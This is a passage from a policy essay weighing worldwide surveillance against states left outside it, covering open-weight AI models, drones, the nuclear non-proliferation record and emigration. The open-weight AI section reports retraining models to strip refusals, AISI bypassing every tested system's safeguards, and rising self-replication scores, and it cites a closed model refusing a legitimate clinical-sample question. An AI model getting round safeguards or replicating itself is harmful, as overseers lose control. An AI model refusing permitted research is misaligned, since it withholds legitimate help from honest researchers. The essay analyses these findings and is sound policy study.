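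Even so, the damage grows only with the number of drones. Killing a million people would take a huge stock of drones, explosives and transport, and the more an attacker gathers, the more chances the police have to notice. Drones also do not multiply after release, so a successful attack on one city leaves the next city no worse off, and with some warning.

A country can do much of the necessary monitoring on its own territory. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at air bases, including some that were thousands of kilometres from the front. Inspecting lorries or putting aircraft under shelter might have helped Russia, and it could have done either without another government's consent. Closer surveillance of workshops in Brazil or Kenya would not have helped.

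Governments are probably the greater danger with this weapon. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a ruler with a robotic army would not need their cooperation. Bostrom's preventive policing would not stop such a ruler, because the ruler would also control the police.

### AI models that anyone can download

The last case is the AI models themselves, which matter mainly because they can spread the other three dangers. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, it can filter requests and ban users. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Anthropic also limits direct access to its most capable models to vetted users.

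A developer has no such control over an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, people in every country can download them within hours, run the model on hardware they own or rent, and share copies. No court or regulator can recall those copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The weakest-link rule therefore applies almost exactly, because one permissive country is enough to make a model available in all the others.

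Users often don't need to remove any safeguards from open-weight models. The blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test that asked models a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, while all the open-weight models answered. An expert gave the best open-weight answers 85% and Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. One of those top answers cost five cents. A single question proves little about dangerous requests, but it does show that refusals by closed models can inconvenience honest researchers without restricting open alternatives.

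In November 2025 the International AI Safety Report (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind closed ones, and a few weeks later AISI cited outside estimates of four to eight months. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind in December 2026. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because trials showed that it helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. If the four-to-eight-month lag applied to that ability too, open-weight models reached the same level by about January 2026. On these figures, safeguards on closed models give only months to put other defences in place.

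Specialised biology tools are even less protected. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing the 2026 edition of the safety report, says that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards. Withholding a tool may not work for long, because coding agents might rebuild it from a published description. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of that ability developed by AISI and SecureBio, and AISI expects agents to get better at it.

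A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering it out of the training data. This may do little against hacking, because a model that is good at programming can probably work out much of it without being taught. Filtering may work better in biology, where more depends on specific facts. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective in open-weight protein models and removed little else of value, but that someone who had the missing data might be able to undo it with further training.

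Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and scarce engineers, so regulators have something to control before the model is released. Worldwide monitoring could then mean checking large data centres rather than private conversations. But falling training costs are weakening this control too. A 2024 California bill would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very capable one for about $6 million.

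Closed weights are not fully secure. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Models might also eventually spread without human help. Their success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although AISI had not seen any model try to replicate itself spontaneously.

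### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks societies should focus on protecting targets. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for speeding up technologies that make attacks less harmful, and for preferring those that don't hand more power to a central authority. He calls this approach "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the *d* also stands for decentralized and democratic. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and helped it keep an unusually decentralized government. A more secure internet would give governments less reason to violate people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and faster vaccines would give them less reason to chase people who spread disease.

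For pandemics, Buterin proposes better ventilation and air filters, ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms, wastewater monitoring, and vaccines that local facilities could make within a month of an outbreak. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out in two months. In this scenario, filters have already slowed transmission, and about 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive.

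The arithmetic is similar to that for vaccination. Suppose clean air prevents a share *a* of infections, and masks and isolation prevent a share *m* of the rest. Each case then leads to (1 − a)(1 − m)R₀ new ones. If *a* is 60% and *m* is 40%, that is 0.24R₀, so the measures would stop any disease with an R₀ below about 4. To stop measles, which has an R₀ of 12 to 18, they would together have to prevent 92 to 94% of infections. Clean air also works against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, and a country can install it without waiting for its neighbours.

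In the 2025 essay, Buterin responds to Bostrom's freedom tag by arguing that the central authority is often the source of the risk. He mentions research funded by several major governments that may have caused Covid, and the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the disease was airborne. Giving a central authority more power would not have made either mistake less likely. Buterin admits that the research origin of Covid is only a possibility, but the general point holds for any threat that begins in a government laboratory.

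The best reply to Buterin is that defences could arrive too late. If cases double every three days, infections would grow about a thousandfold before a vaccine that took one month was ready. A pathogen that spread undetected for weeks would infect even more people by then, and an attacker could choose one that the available defences work poorly against. Fitting filters in the world's buildings would take decades, with poor countries probably last, and an attacker would need to succeed only once in that time.

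Buterin received a similar objection from people worried about AI and found it the most compelling of those he received. They argued that powerful AI may be only a few years away, so there may be no time to build the defences. His answer includes legal liability and, if that proves too weak, the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. That cut would need international control of industrial AI chips, so his programme also includes a form of worldwide control. But he deliberately leaves out consumer laptops and accepts a gap of up to a tenth, to avoid coercing small countries. A slowdown can work despite such a gap, unlike an effort to stop Bostrom's pathogen.

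Bostrom's and Buterin's positions overlap in practice. Bostrom concedes that one might begin by patching the most dangerous domains, and his mild proposals for biology include checks by suppliers. Those checks would complement Buterin's air filters, because they reduce the number of attacks while the filters reduce the harm from attacks that get through. Bostrom and Buterin disagree about what to do if this combination proves inadequate. Nobody can yet know that it is inadequate, because governments have barely started on either part.

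The table shows the results of the five tests for each of the four cases. The argument for universal coverage is strongest when the answers in a column are yes, yes, no, yes, no.

| | Engineered pathogens | Cyberattacks | Armed drones | Downloadable AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can one event harm everyone?** | Yes, if contagious enough | Rarely; shared software is the main exception | No | Only through what people do with the model |
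| **Can it start anywhere?** | Increasingly, but it still takes a laboratory | Yes | The launch must be near the target | Leading models need large data centres; copies run almost anywhere |
| **Are the inputs scarce?** | Partly: synthetic DNA is a leaky chokepoint | No | No | Yes before release (chips and engineers), no afterwards |
| **Can the activity relocate?** | Yes, at some cost | Yes, in minutes | Workshops can, attacks cannot | Data centres slowly, copies at once |
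| **Can defences absorb an attack?** | Partly, and perhaps too slowly | Mostly, except for physical damage | Partly, and the damage stays local | Depends on the weapon the model helps to make |
| **What would need worldwide coverage?** | DNA suppliers, machine makers and high-risk laboratories, including state ones | Little | Little | Large-scale training, before release |

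## How control regimes have worked with states outside them

Bostrom's case for compelling every state to take part assumes that a regime would fail if some states stayed outside it. Governments have run control regimes with states outside them for decades, and the best-studied one, on nuclear weapons, has turned out much better than most forecasters expected.

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 1957, American intelligence analysts expected Sweden to produce its first nuclear weapons in about 1961, according to Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*. Their list of ten leading candidates also included Canada and Japan,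 but none of the three countries has ever built a nuclear weapon.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. More than 190 countries have joined.

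India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined either, but it has no nuclear programme. These five countries contain more than a fifth of the world's people, so the treaty covers a smaller share of the world's people than of its countries.

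South Africa dismantled the nuclear bombs it had built, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the ones they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Potter adds that most countries that began military nuclear research abandoned it well before they had a weapon.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check members' promises through a system called safeguards. A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors measure the material, compare the amounts with the state's accounts, and leave cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved it between visits. They also collect particles from surfaces for laboratory analysis. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, but its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot establish that the material has stayed in civilian use.

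These checks can reveal undeclared activity. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples from the sealed boxes in which workers had handled the plutonium. Separation removes americium, an element that builds up again as the plutonium decays, so the amount present helps to date the separation. According to *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026), the inspectors concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium three times between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that it had 7 to 14 kilograms, roughly a hundred times what it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two waste sites that could have settled the matter, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council.

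Peh and Park count this as a success because the treaty was designed to detect cheating and leaves enforcement to others. That is fair to the inspectors, but North Korea still got nuclear weapons. Someone judging a monitoring system for pathogens would also want to know whether a state that cheated got the weapon.

Safeguards have missed entire programmes too. After the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces found that Iraq, a treaty member, had a bomb design and might have been less than a year from a nuclear test. Inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct but not whether they were complete, and some of the secret work took place next to buildings they visited. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places in countries that accept it. CSIS counted 133 such countries by 2021. Syria had not accepted it, and the agency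 largely missed the reactor that Israel bombed there in 2007.

### How much of the restraint the treaty caused

The low number of nuclear states does not prove that the treaty worked, since countries may have joined because they never wanted a bomb.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using data for 1970 to 2000. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with similar non-members. If the matching is good, the two countries in each pair wanted weapons about equally, and any difference in what they did is probably due to the treaty. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

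The same CSIS essay doubts that any statistical design can settle the question. An ideal experiment would assign membership at random or rerun history without the treaty, but governments choose whether to join, and they hide their reasons. One government joins because it has no interest in weapons. Another wants them but joins under pressure from its allies, and inspectors then hinder its efforts. A third wants them but stays in a treaty its predecessors joined, for fear that leaving would reveal its plans. All three look the same in the data. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call this kind of problem a "fundamentally unidentified question".

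Matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe. If the states that stayed out wanted weapons more than their records showed, the nearly sixfold difference exaggerates the treaty's effect, though the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Of 13 earlier studies that looked for a statistical relationship, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Potter describes one by Philipp Bleek, which found that signing had no effect on whether states started a weapons programme but made them less likely to finish it. The political scientist Etel Solingen examined nine countries and found that most decisions to stay non-nuclear, such as those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, came before ratification and did not result from it.

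The treaty probably restrained some states, though by less than the sixfold figure suggests. Jacques Hymans, another scholar Potter discusses, thinks it has succeeded mainly because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". If that is right, gaps in the regime did little harm because few governments wanted to use them. The treaty's success would then be no reason to expect a similar regime to contain a weapon that thousands of private individuals wanted.

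### Iran and North Korea in late 2026

Iran is still a treaty member, but the IAEA no longer knows where the country's most dangerous nuclear material is. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of those sites since. The IAEA puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for about 17 months. They also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit the day the bombing began.

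The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In November Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it could not discuss inspections while it was under threat. Inspectors had visited only one Iranian site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Some Iranian politicians want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) altogether, and lawmakers submitted a bill to do so in September, according to the state broadcaster Press TV, in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

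Bombing a suspect state can delay its nuclear programme while making it harder to find out what remains. The 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants it was known to be running. They also ended the inspections from which other governments had learned where the uranium was.

North Korea has not admitted inspectors since 2009, so the IAEA relies on satellite images and public information. These sources were enough to detect an extension to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Construction was under way by mid-September 2026, and the exterior was complete by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Satellite images cannot show how much uranium North Korea enriches inside the building.

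### Tools that reach non-members

Other states have five main ways to influence a state that has not agreed to a treaty's rules, through what it buys, sells and fears.

**Supplier cartels.** India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied after India promised to use it peacefully. The following year, seven exporting countries began meeting as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods. Since 1992 they have generally refused to sell nuclear fuel and equipment to countries that keep any of their nuclear sites closed to the IAEA, though the five recognised nuclear states are exempt. A country refused these goods has to make them itself or smuggle them, which can take years. A cartel can work with a few dozen members because only the countries that make the goods have to cooperate.

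A cartel can also make exceptions for an important customer. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, at the urging of the United States, although India had neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) nor given up its weapons. Offering goods as a reward for joining a treaty may not bring prompt compliance. The Soviet Union would sell North Korea four power reactors only if it joined the NPT. North Korea therefore joined in 1985, but it did not accept full inspections until 1992.

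**Trade bans.** The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. It banned members from buying these chemicals from non-members, and later from selling the chemicals to them or buying their products that contained them. Suppose a country saves *s* by staying out, and loses trade worth *t* with each of the *n* countries that have joined. Joining becomes the better choice once *nt* is greater than *s*, so each new member adds to the pressure on the rest. While few countries have joined, something else has to attract members. Richer countries helped by setting up a fund in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

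The protocol also lets members trade with a state that hasn't joined as though it had, if that state can show that it meets the same limits. A similar rule for dangerous biology would let a country refuse to record its citizens' conversations if it could show that it controlled its laboratories. Trade bans have less effect on secret weapons than on refrigerators, because a plotter growing a pathogen has nothing to export. But the bans could still put pressure on a government that wanted to buy laboratory equipment for its hospitals and universities.

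**Interdiction** means stopping a shipment in transit. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it continue because no law forbade the sale. The next year the United States and ten other countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative. Participants agree to search suspicious ships in their own ports and waters, and to consider letting others board ships that fly their flags. The initiative creates no new right to stop foreign ships on the high seas. Interdiction also depends on good intelligence and on cargo large enough to find, so it works much better for machinery than for a vial of virus or a computer file.

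Sanctions make a weapons programme more expensive by cutting a country off from trade, loans or banks. Their record looks worse than it is, because a government that gives up when threatened never becomes a sanctions case. CSIS makes the same point about inspections, noting that nobody can count the programmes that governments decided not to start. Sanctions are weak when a powerful state protects the target. The Security Council first imposed them on North Korea over its nuclear programme in 2006, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on violations.

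**Security guarantees** from a powerful ally reduce a country's need for nuclear weapons. They also give the ally leverage, because it can threaten to withdraw its protection, as the United States did in the 1970s when South Korea was working on a weapon. Potter reports Solingen's doubts about how well guarantees work. Superpower commitments did not stop North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan from seeking weapons, and Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil reversed course for reasons unrelated to guarantees. Weaker promises can fail completely. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on its soil, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

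All five tools act on governments, which have territory, trade and other things to lose. The tools could push a government to police the few people who want to destroy civilization, but they would not deter those people themselves.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, spread nuclear weapons technology from one holdout, Pakistan, to several other countries. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. He took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and Pakistan used them to build its bomb. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which also received a warhead design.

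The network evaded the supplier cartel by splitting its orders. A factory in Malaysia machined centrifuge parts, traders in Dubai forwarded them, and partners in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa supplied other equipment. A firm could make one component without knowing what it was for. All of these countries had joined the NPT by the time Libya placed its orders in the late 1990s.

American and British intelligence eventually penetrated the network. In October 2003 a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed the cargo. Libya was already in secret talks with the United States and Britain, and it renounced its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

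Khan's sales are good evidence for Bostrom's worry about holdouts. Tolerating Pakistan's bomb also meant tolerating a supplier that the cartel did not control. Bringing Pakistan into the treaty might not have been enough, however, because much of the manufacturing took place in member countries with weak export controls. The Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control such exports and leaves each government to enforce the rules. The resolution covers every state without central control, but many governments enforce it badly.

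### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons since 1975. The convention does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

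Much of the Soviet work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox, which Soviet vaccine had helped to eradicate. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the plant.

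Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

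Universal membership would have made no difference to Biopreparat, which operated inside a member state. A proposal for worldwide monitoring must therefore specify who may enter a government's laboratories and what happens if that government refuses.

Pasechnik's defection shows that exit can help expose weapons programmes as well as protect dissidents. He could tell Britain what he knew because it lay beyond the Soviet government's control. Similarly, Iranian opposition groups revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed what they were, as Peh and Park note. A single global regime might watch ordinary people more closely than any government does now, but insiders who discovered that the regime was making weapons would have no foreign government to tell.

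### Where the nuclear record applies

Nuclear controls have advantages that controls on pathogens would lack. Making the material for a bomb takes uncommon equipment and usually a plant large enough for satellites to find. The IAEA counts 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one weapon, and the material does not multiply. A virus sample can weigh less than a gram, and whoever has it can grow more with ordinary laboratory equipment.

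The nuclear regime has also had time to respond. Thirteen years passed between the IAEA's finding against North Korea and the country's first nuclear test, though governments used that time badly. Someone working on a pathogen might need only months, and might do nothing visible from outside the building.

The world has also survived the nuclear regime's failures. North Korea has had the bomb for 20 years without using it, presumably because its rulers expect retaliation. Bostrom's argument, however, concerns people whom retaliation would not deter and a weapon for which one failure could be too many. A regime that let through five pandemics of the kind he describes would be worthless, even though one that lets through five new nuclear states in half a century may be a reasonable success.

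The record applies much better to goods that few countries can supply. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Governments that host the main chipmakers and their suppliers could therefore set conditions on large-scale AI training without every other country's agreement, at least until a rival supplier appeared. Makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers could form a similar group. Both groups would face buyers who split their orders or go through middlemen, as A. Q. Khan did. Neither group could recall a published AI model or stop someone who already had a pathogen.

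Biological controls could also include inspections of state laboratories, as nuclear controls do. Inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites, since Iraq's case shows that declarations alone guarantee little. Their job would be harder than that of nuclear inspectors, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon.

### Signs of a tolerable holdout

NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, lists three things that help to make an arms-control agreement viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, the speed of detection and the response. The same considerations give a rough test for a state outside an agreement. Let W be the time between the first step that outsiders could detect and a usable weapon, D the time they take to notice that step, and R the time they need to stop the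 work. They can afford to wait only if

D + R < W

South Sudan passes this test easily, because it would need many years to build a bomb. Iran is a member, but its stockpile does badly. The uranium is already close to weapons grade, so W is short, and without inspectors D could be very long. For a pathogen that an amateur could make at home, D might be longer than W in every country, including members of the regime.

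Several other signs help to separate a holdout that the world can live with from one that it cannot:

- *It depends on foreign suppliers.* A state that must import scarce machines or materials gives outsiders a way to slow it down, and its orders may reveal what it is doing.
- *It keeps the technology to itself.* Pakistan became much more dangerous to other countries once Khan began selling.
- *The danger comes from its government.* Other states can threaten or bargain with a government. If any resident could make the weapon, the important question is whether the government can stop them.
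- *It has effective controls of its own.* A state that licenses high-risk laboratories, screens DNA orders and lets foreign experts check its work may be safer than a member that does these things only on paper.

A country's refusal to join a global surveillance system would be harder to interpret than a refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Peh and Park treat refusal to join the NPT as a warning sign, and India and Pakistan did want to keep their weapons options open. That inference works because joining is a fairly small burden for a country that does not want a bomb. Universal surveillance would be a heavy burden on every country, even those with nothing to hide, so a refusal might show only that a government took its citizens' privacy seriously. An assessor should look at what a country does about its laboratories before treating its refusal as a threat.

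## Leaving the country as protection from surveillance

A country that stays outside a global surveillance system leaves a gap in its coverage, but it also gives people inside the system somewhere to go. Leaving can save people by putting them beyond the reach of the police who were watching them. It can also restrain the government, because rulers who might lose workers, skills and money have a reason to treat people better.

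Leaving a country can protect the person who leaves without restraining its government. Albert Hirschman, the economist behind the terms exit and voice, left Germany in 1933 and later traced his interest in the subject to that experience, according to Heins (2020). He recalled that most young Jews emigrated in the years after Hitler took power, leaving a much weaker community behind. Emigration may well have saved his life, but it did not restrain the Nazi government, which at that time wanted Jews to leave.

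Whether departures restrain a government depends on who goes. Suppose a new surveillance measure is worth b to the rulers, and each person i who leaves because of it costs them vᵢ. The measure benefits the rulers as long as

b > v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

For a surgeon or an investor, v is positive, but for someone who organises strikes it may be negative, because the rulers are glad when they leave. A government that can choose who leaves can keep the total v of emigrants low or even below zero.

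### Foot voting and a world government

The law professor Ilya Somin uses the term "foot voting" for choosing a government by moving to a place it rules. Somin (2017) argues in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* that foot voting is in some ways better than voting in elections. One ballot almost never changes the result, but a person who moves nearly always ends up under a different government. People considering a move therefore have more reason than voters to find out what each government is like.

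Somin favours mostly open borders, and he opposes world government because nobody could move away from it. People could vote it out while it was democratic, but it might not stay democratic, and even democracies adopt very harmful policies. In a later essay for the Cato Institute, he adds that a world government would end the competition for investment and productive workers that now limits how heavily states can tax and regulate.

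Somin concedes that a world state might make foot voting easier in one respect, by removing the barriers that nations now put up against migrants. People could then choose among its regions on any matter the regions still controlled. He doubts that this would happen, since many governments restrict movement even inside their own borders. But if it did, people who cannot get a visa to a richer country today could gain a great deal.

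Free movement between regions would not protect anyone from surveillance that all the regions shared. Today a government can no longer watch an exile's daily life, because its street cameras and phone companies do not operate beyond the border, and the exile's new employer and bank cannot see the government's files. A shared system would remove these protections. Similarly, an American who moves from Ohio to Texas escapes Ohio's taxes but can still be arrested on a federal warrant.

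A region could offer some refuge if its police and courts were free to refuse the central authority's requests, but the system would then no longer have unitary control.

### Emigration as a safety valve

East Germany at first let people leave freely, partly to rid itself of former fascists. Between 1949 and 1961, 2.7 million people left, about 15% of the 1949 population. Many were young and well educated, and officials warned that the exodus endangered the country's industrial plans. The departures put pressure on the government, which responded by building the Berlin Wall.

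Even after the Wall went up, the government let an average of 25,000 people leave each year from 1962 to 1988, and it chose them carefully. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, examined more than 500 randomly selected applications from the state archives. Applicants who had actively opposed the regime were more likely to get permission, as were pensioners. Professionals were less likely to get it. In one file, an official objected that losing a doctor or nurse would harm patients.

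Letting opponents leave gives people who want to emigrate a reason to protest. East Germany dealt with this problem by punishing applicants. Active opponents were more likely to get out, but also more likely to face surveillance or prison for having applied, so only the most determined persisted. Michel and colleagues call this policy a "targeted safety valve". The applications also gave the secret police information they struggled to get in other ways, because applying exposed people who had kept their opinions private.

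Cuba used emigration in a similar way. In 1980 about 125,000 people left for Florida from the port of Mariel. The government chose several thousand current and former political prisoners to leave, along with about 10,000 protesters who had occupied the Peruvian embassy. Mobs beat some of the people who applied to leave. Cuban exiles continued to oppose the government from the United States, with American help, but the government was still in power four decades later. Michel and colleagues argue that opponents abroad usually threaten a regime less than they would at home.

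The relief can be temporary. In late 1983 East Germany gave in to international pressure and made leaving easier, and an additional 65,200 people left. Lueders (2025), in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, compared how crime changed in counties that lost many people and counties that lost few. Crime at first fell where more people had left, which suggests that the government had got rid of some troublemakers. But several years later, attempts to cross the border illegally rose sharply in those counties. People who had stayed now had more friends and relatives in the West, and they had seen which tactics worked. An internal government report estimated that each permitted exit produced one or two new applicants to leave.

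### The East German exodus of 1989

In May 1989 Hungary began taking down the fence along its border with Austria. East Germans could travel to Hungary on holiday, and thousands went there that summer hoping to cross. Under a 1969 agreement Hungary had to stop them, but on 11 September it suspended the agreement and let them through. More than 10,000 left in the first three days. Others took refuge in the West German embassy in Prague and later travelled west on special trains.

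Protest grew at the same time. About a thousand people demonstrated in Leipzig in early September, and about 70,000 on 9 October. Bleiker (1993), in *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany*, reports 300,000 demonstrators in Leipzig on 23 October and more than half a million in East Berlin on 4 November. Five days later the government opened its borders to the West.

Hirschman had mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, since people who leave are no longer there to complain. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) concluded that the two had worked together to bring down the East German regime. Some demonstrators shouted "We want out", while others answered "We're staying here". Activists told him that the second slogan also meant "You won't get rid of us", which was a threat to a government that had been sending its critics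 abroad for years.

Departures can set off protest because they are hard to hide. In a country full of informers, people conceal their opinions, and each may think that few others share them. When thousands of people leave within days and West German television shows them leaving, those who remain learn that discontent is widespread and that the government is losing control. But emigration also removes people who might have organised a protest.

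Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested both effects in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003), using emigration and protest figures from East German counties. Up to a point, counties with more emigration had more protest, as the signal grew stronger. Beyond that point, more emigration went with less protest, because it broke up the networks of friends and colleagues on which protest depended. An earlier version of Lueders's paper found that emigration in the 1980s similarly reduced participation in the 1989 revolution, though growing demand to leave among those who had stayed offset part of that effect.

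Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that where surveillance is as coercive as it was in East Germany, protest needs a trigger from outside, such as a sudden chance to leave. Hungary could provide that chance in 1989 because it controlled its own border and could stop enforcing East Germany's travel rules. A world with one surveillance system could not have that kind of trigger, because no country would be outside the system.

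Schoppa (2022) argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that citizens have influence when leaving is easy, and also when leaving is so hard that they have to organise. They have the least influence in between. If he is right, people who could not leave a world regime might resist it more strongly, which would make the loss of exit less worrying. East Germany gives this idea little support, since leaving was very hard for 28 years and mass protest came only when it became easier. A world regime that could break up protests at the planning stage would weaken the effect further.

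East Germany is only one case, and an unusual one, because West Germany gave East German emigrants citizenship automatically and they already spoke the language. Revolt also does not always require exit. In Poland, the Solidarity trade union gained about ten million members in 1980 and 1981 without a mass exodus to trigger its growth.

### Barriers to leaving today

Lueders reports that 79% of autocracies restrict foreign travel or emigration to some extent, compared with 4% of democracies. Some autocracies require exit visas, some keep lists of people barred from travel, and others withhold passports. China confiscated the artist Ai Weiwei's passport in 2011 and returned it in 2015. A government can also withhold passports from citizens who are already abroad. Belarusian embassies have not renewed passports since September 2023, so an exile whose passport expires must either risk going home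 or live without a valid one.

A person who leaves a country also needs another one to admit them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave any country, but no country has a general duty to let foreigners in. Refugee law forbids governments from sending people back to persecution, but this helps only if officials hear the person's claim and decide it fairly. In 2024 the United States partly suspended the processing of asylum claims at its southern border. In 2025 it deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, and Russian authorities arrested both on their return.

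Leaving also usually requires savings, money for travel, and skills that employers abroad will pay for, which is why Michel and colleagues think emigration appeals most to a discontented middle class. Poorer people are more likely to end up in a neighbouring country, where they may not be much safer. Yana Gorokhovskaia, a researcher at the American rights organisation Freedom House, says immigration restrictions also keep dissidents in what she calls "authoritarian neighborhoods", according to The Daily Tribune's *Global Surge in ‘Transnational Repression’ Alarms Rights Group*.

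Even so, many people do leave autocracies. In 2019 about 125 million of the world's 270 million migrants came from them, and most had left legally. Many moved for work or family rather than to escape the police, so these figures are weak evidence that the people in most danger can leave.

### Governments that pursue exiles

*Transnational repression* is a government's effort to silence critics who live abroad. Freedom House counts physical incidents, such as killings, kidnappings, detentions and forced returns. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) recorded 126 incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's, were responsible. The incidents took place in over 100 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy*.

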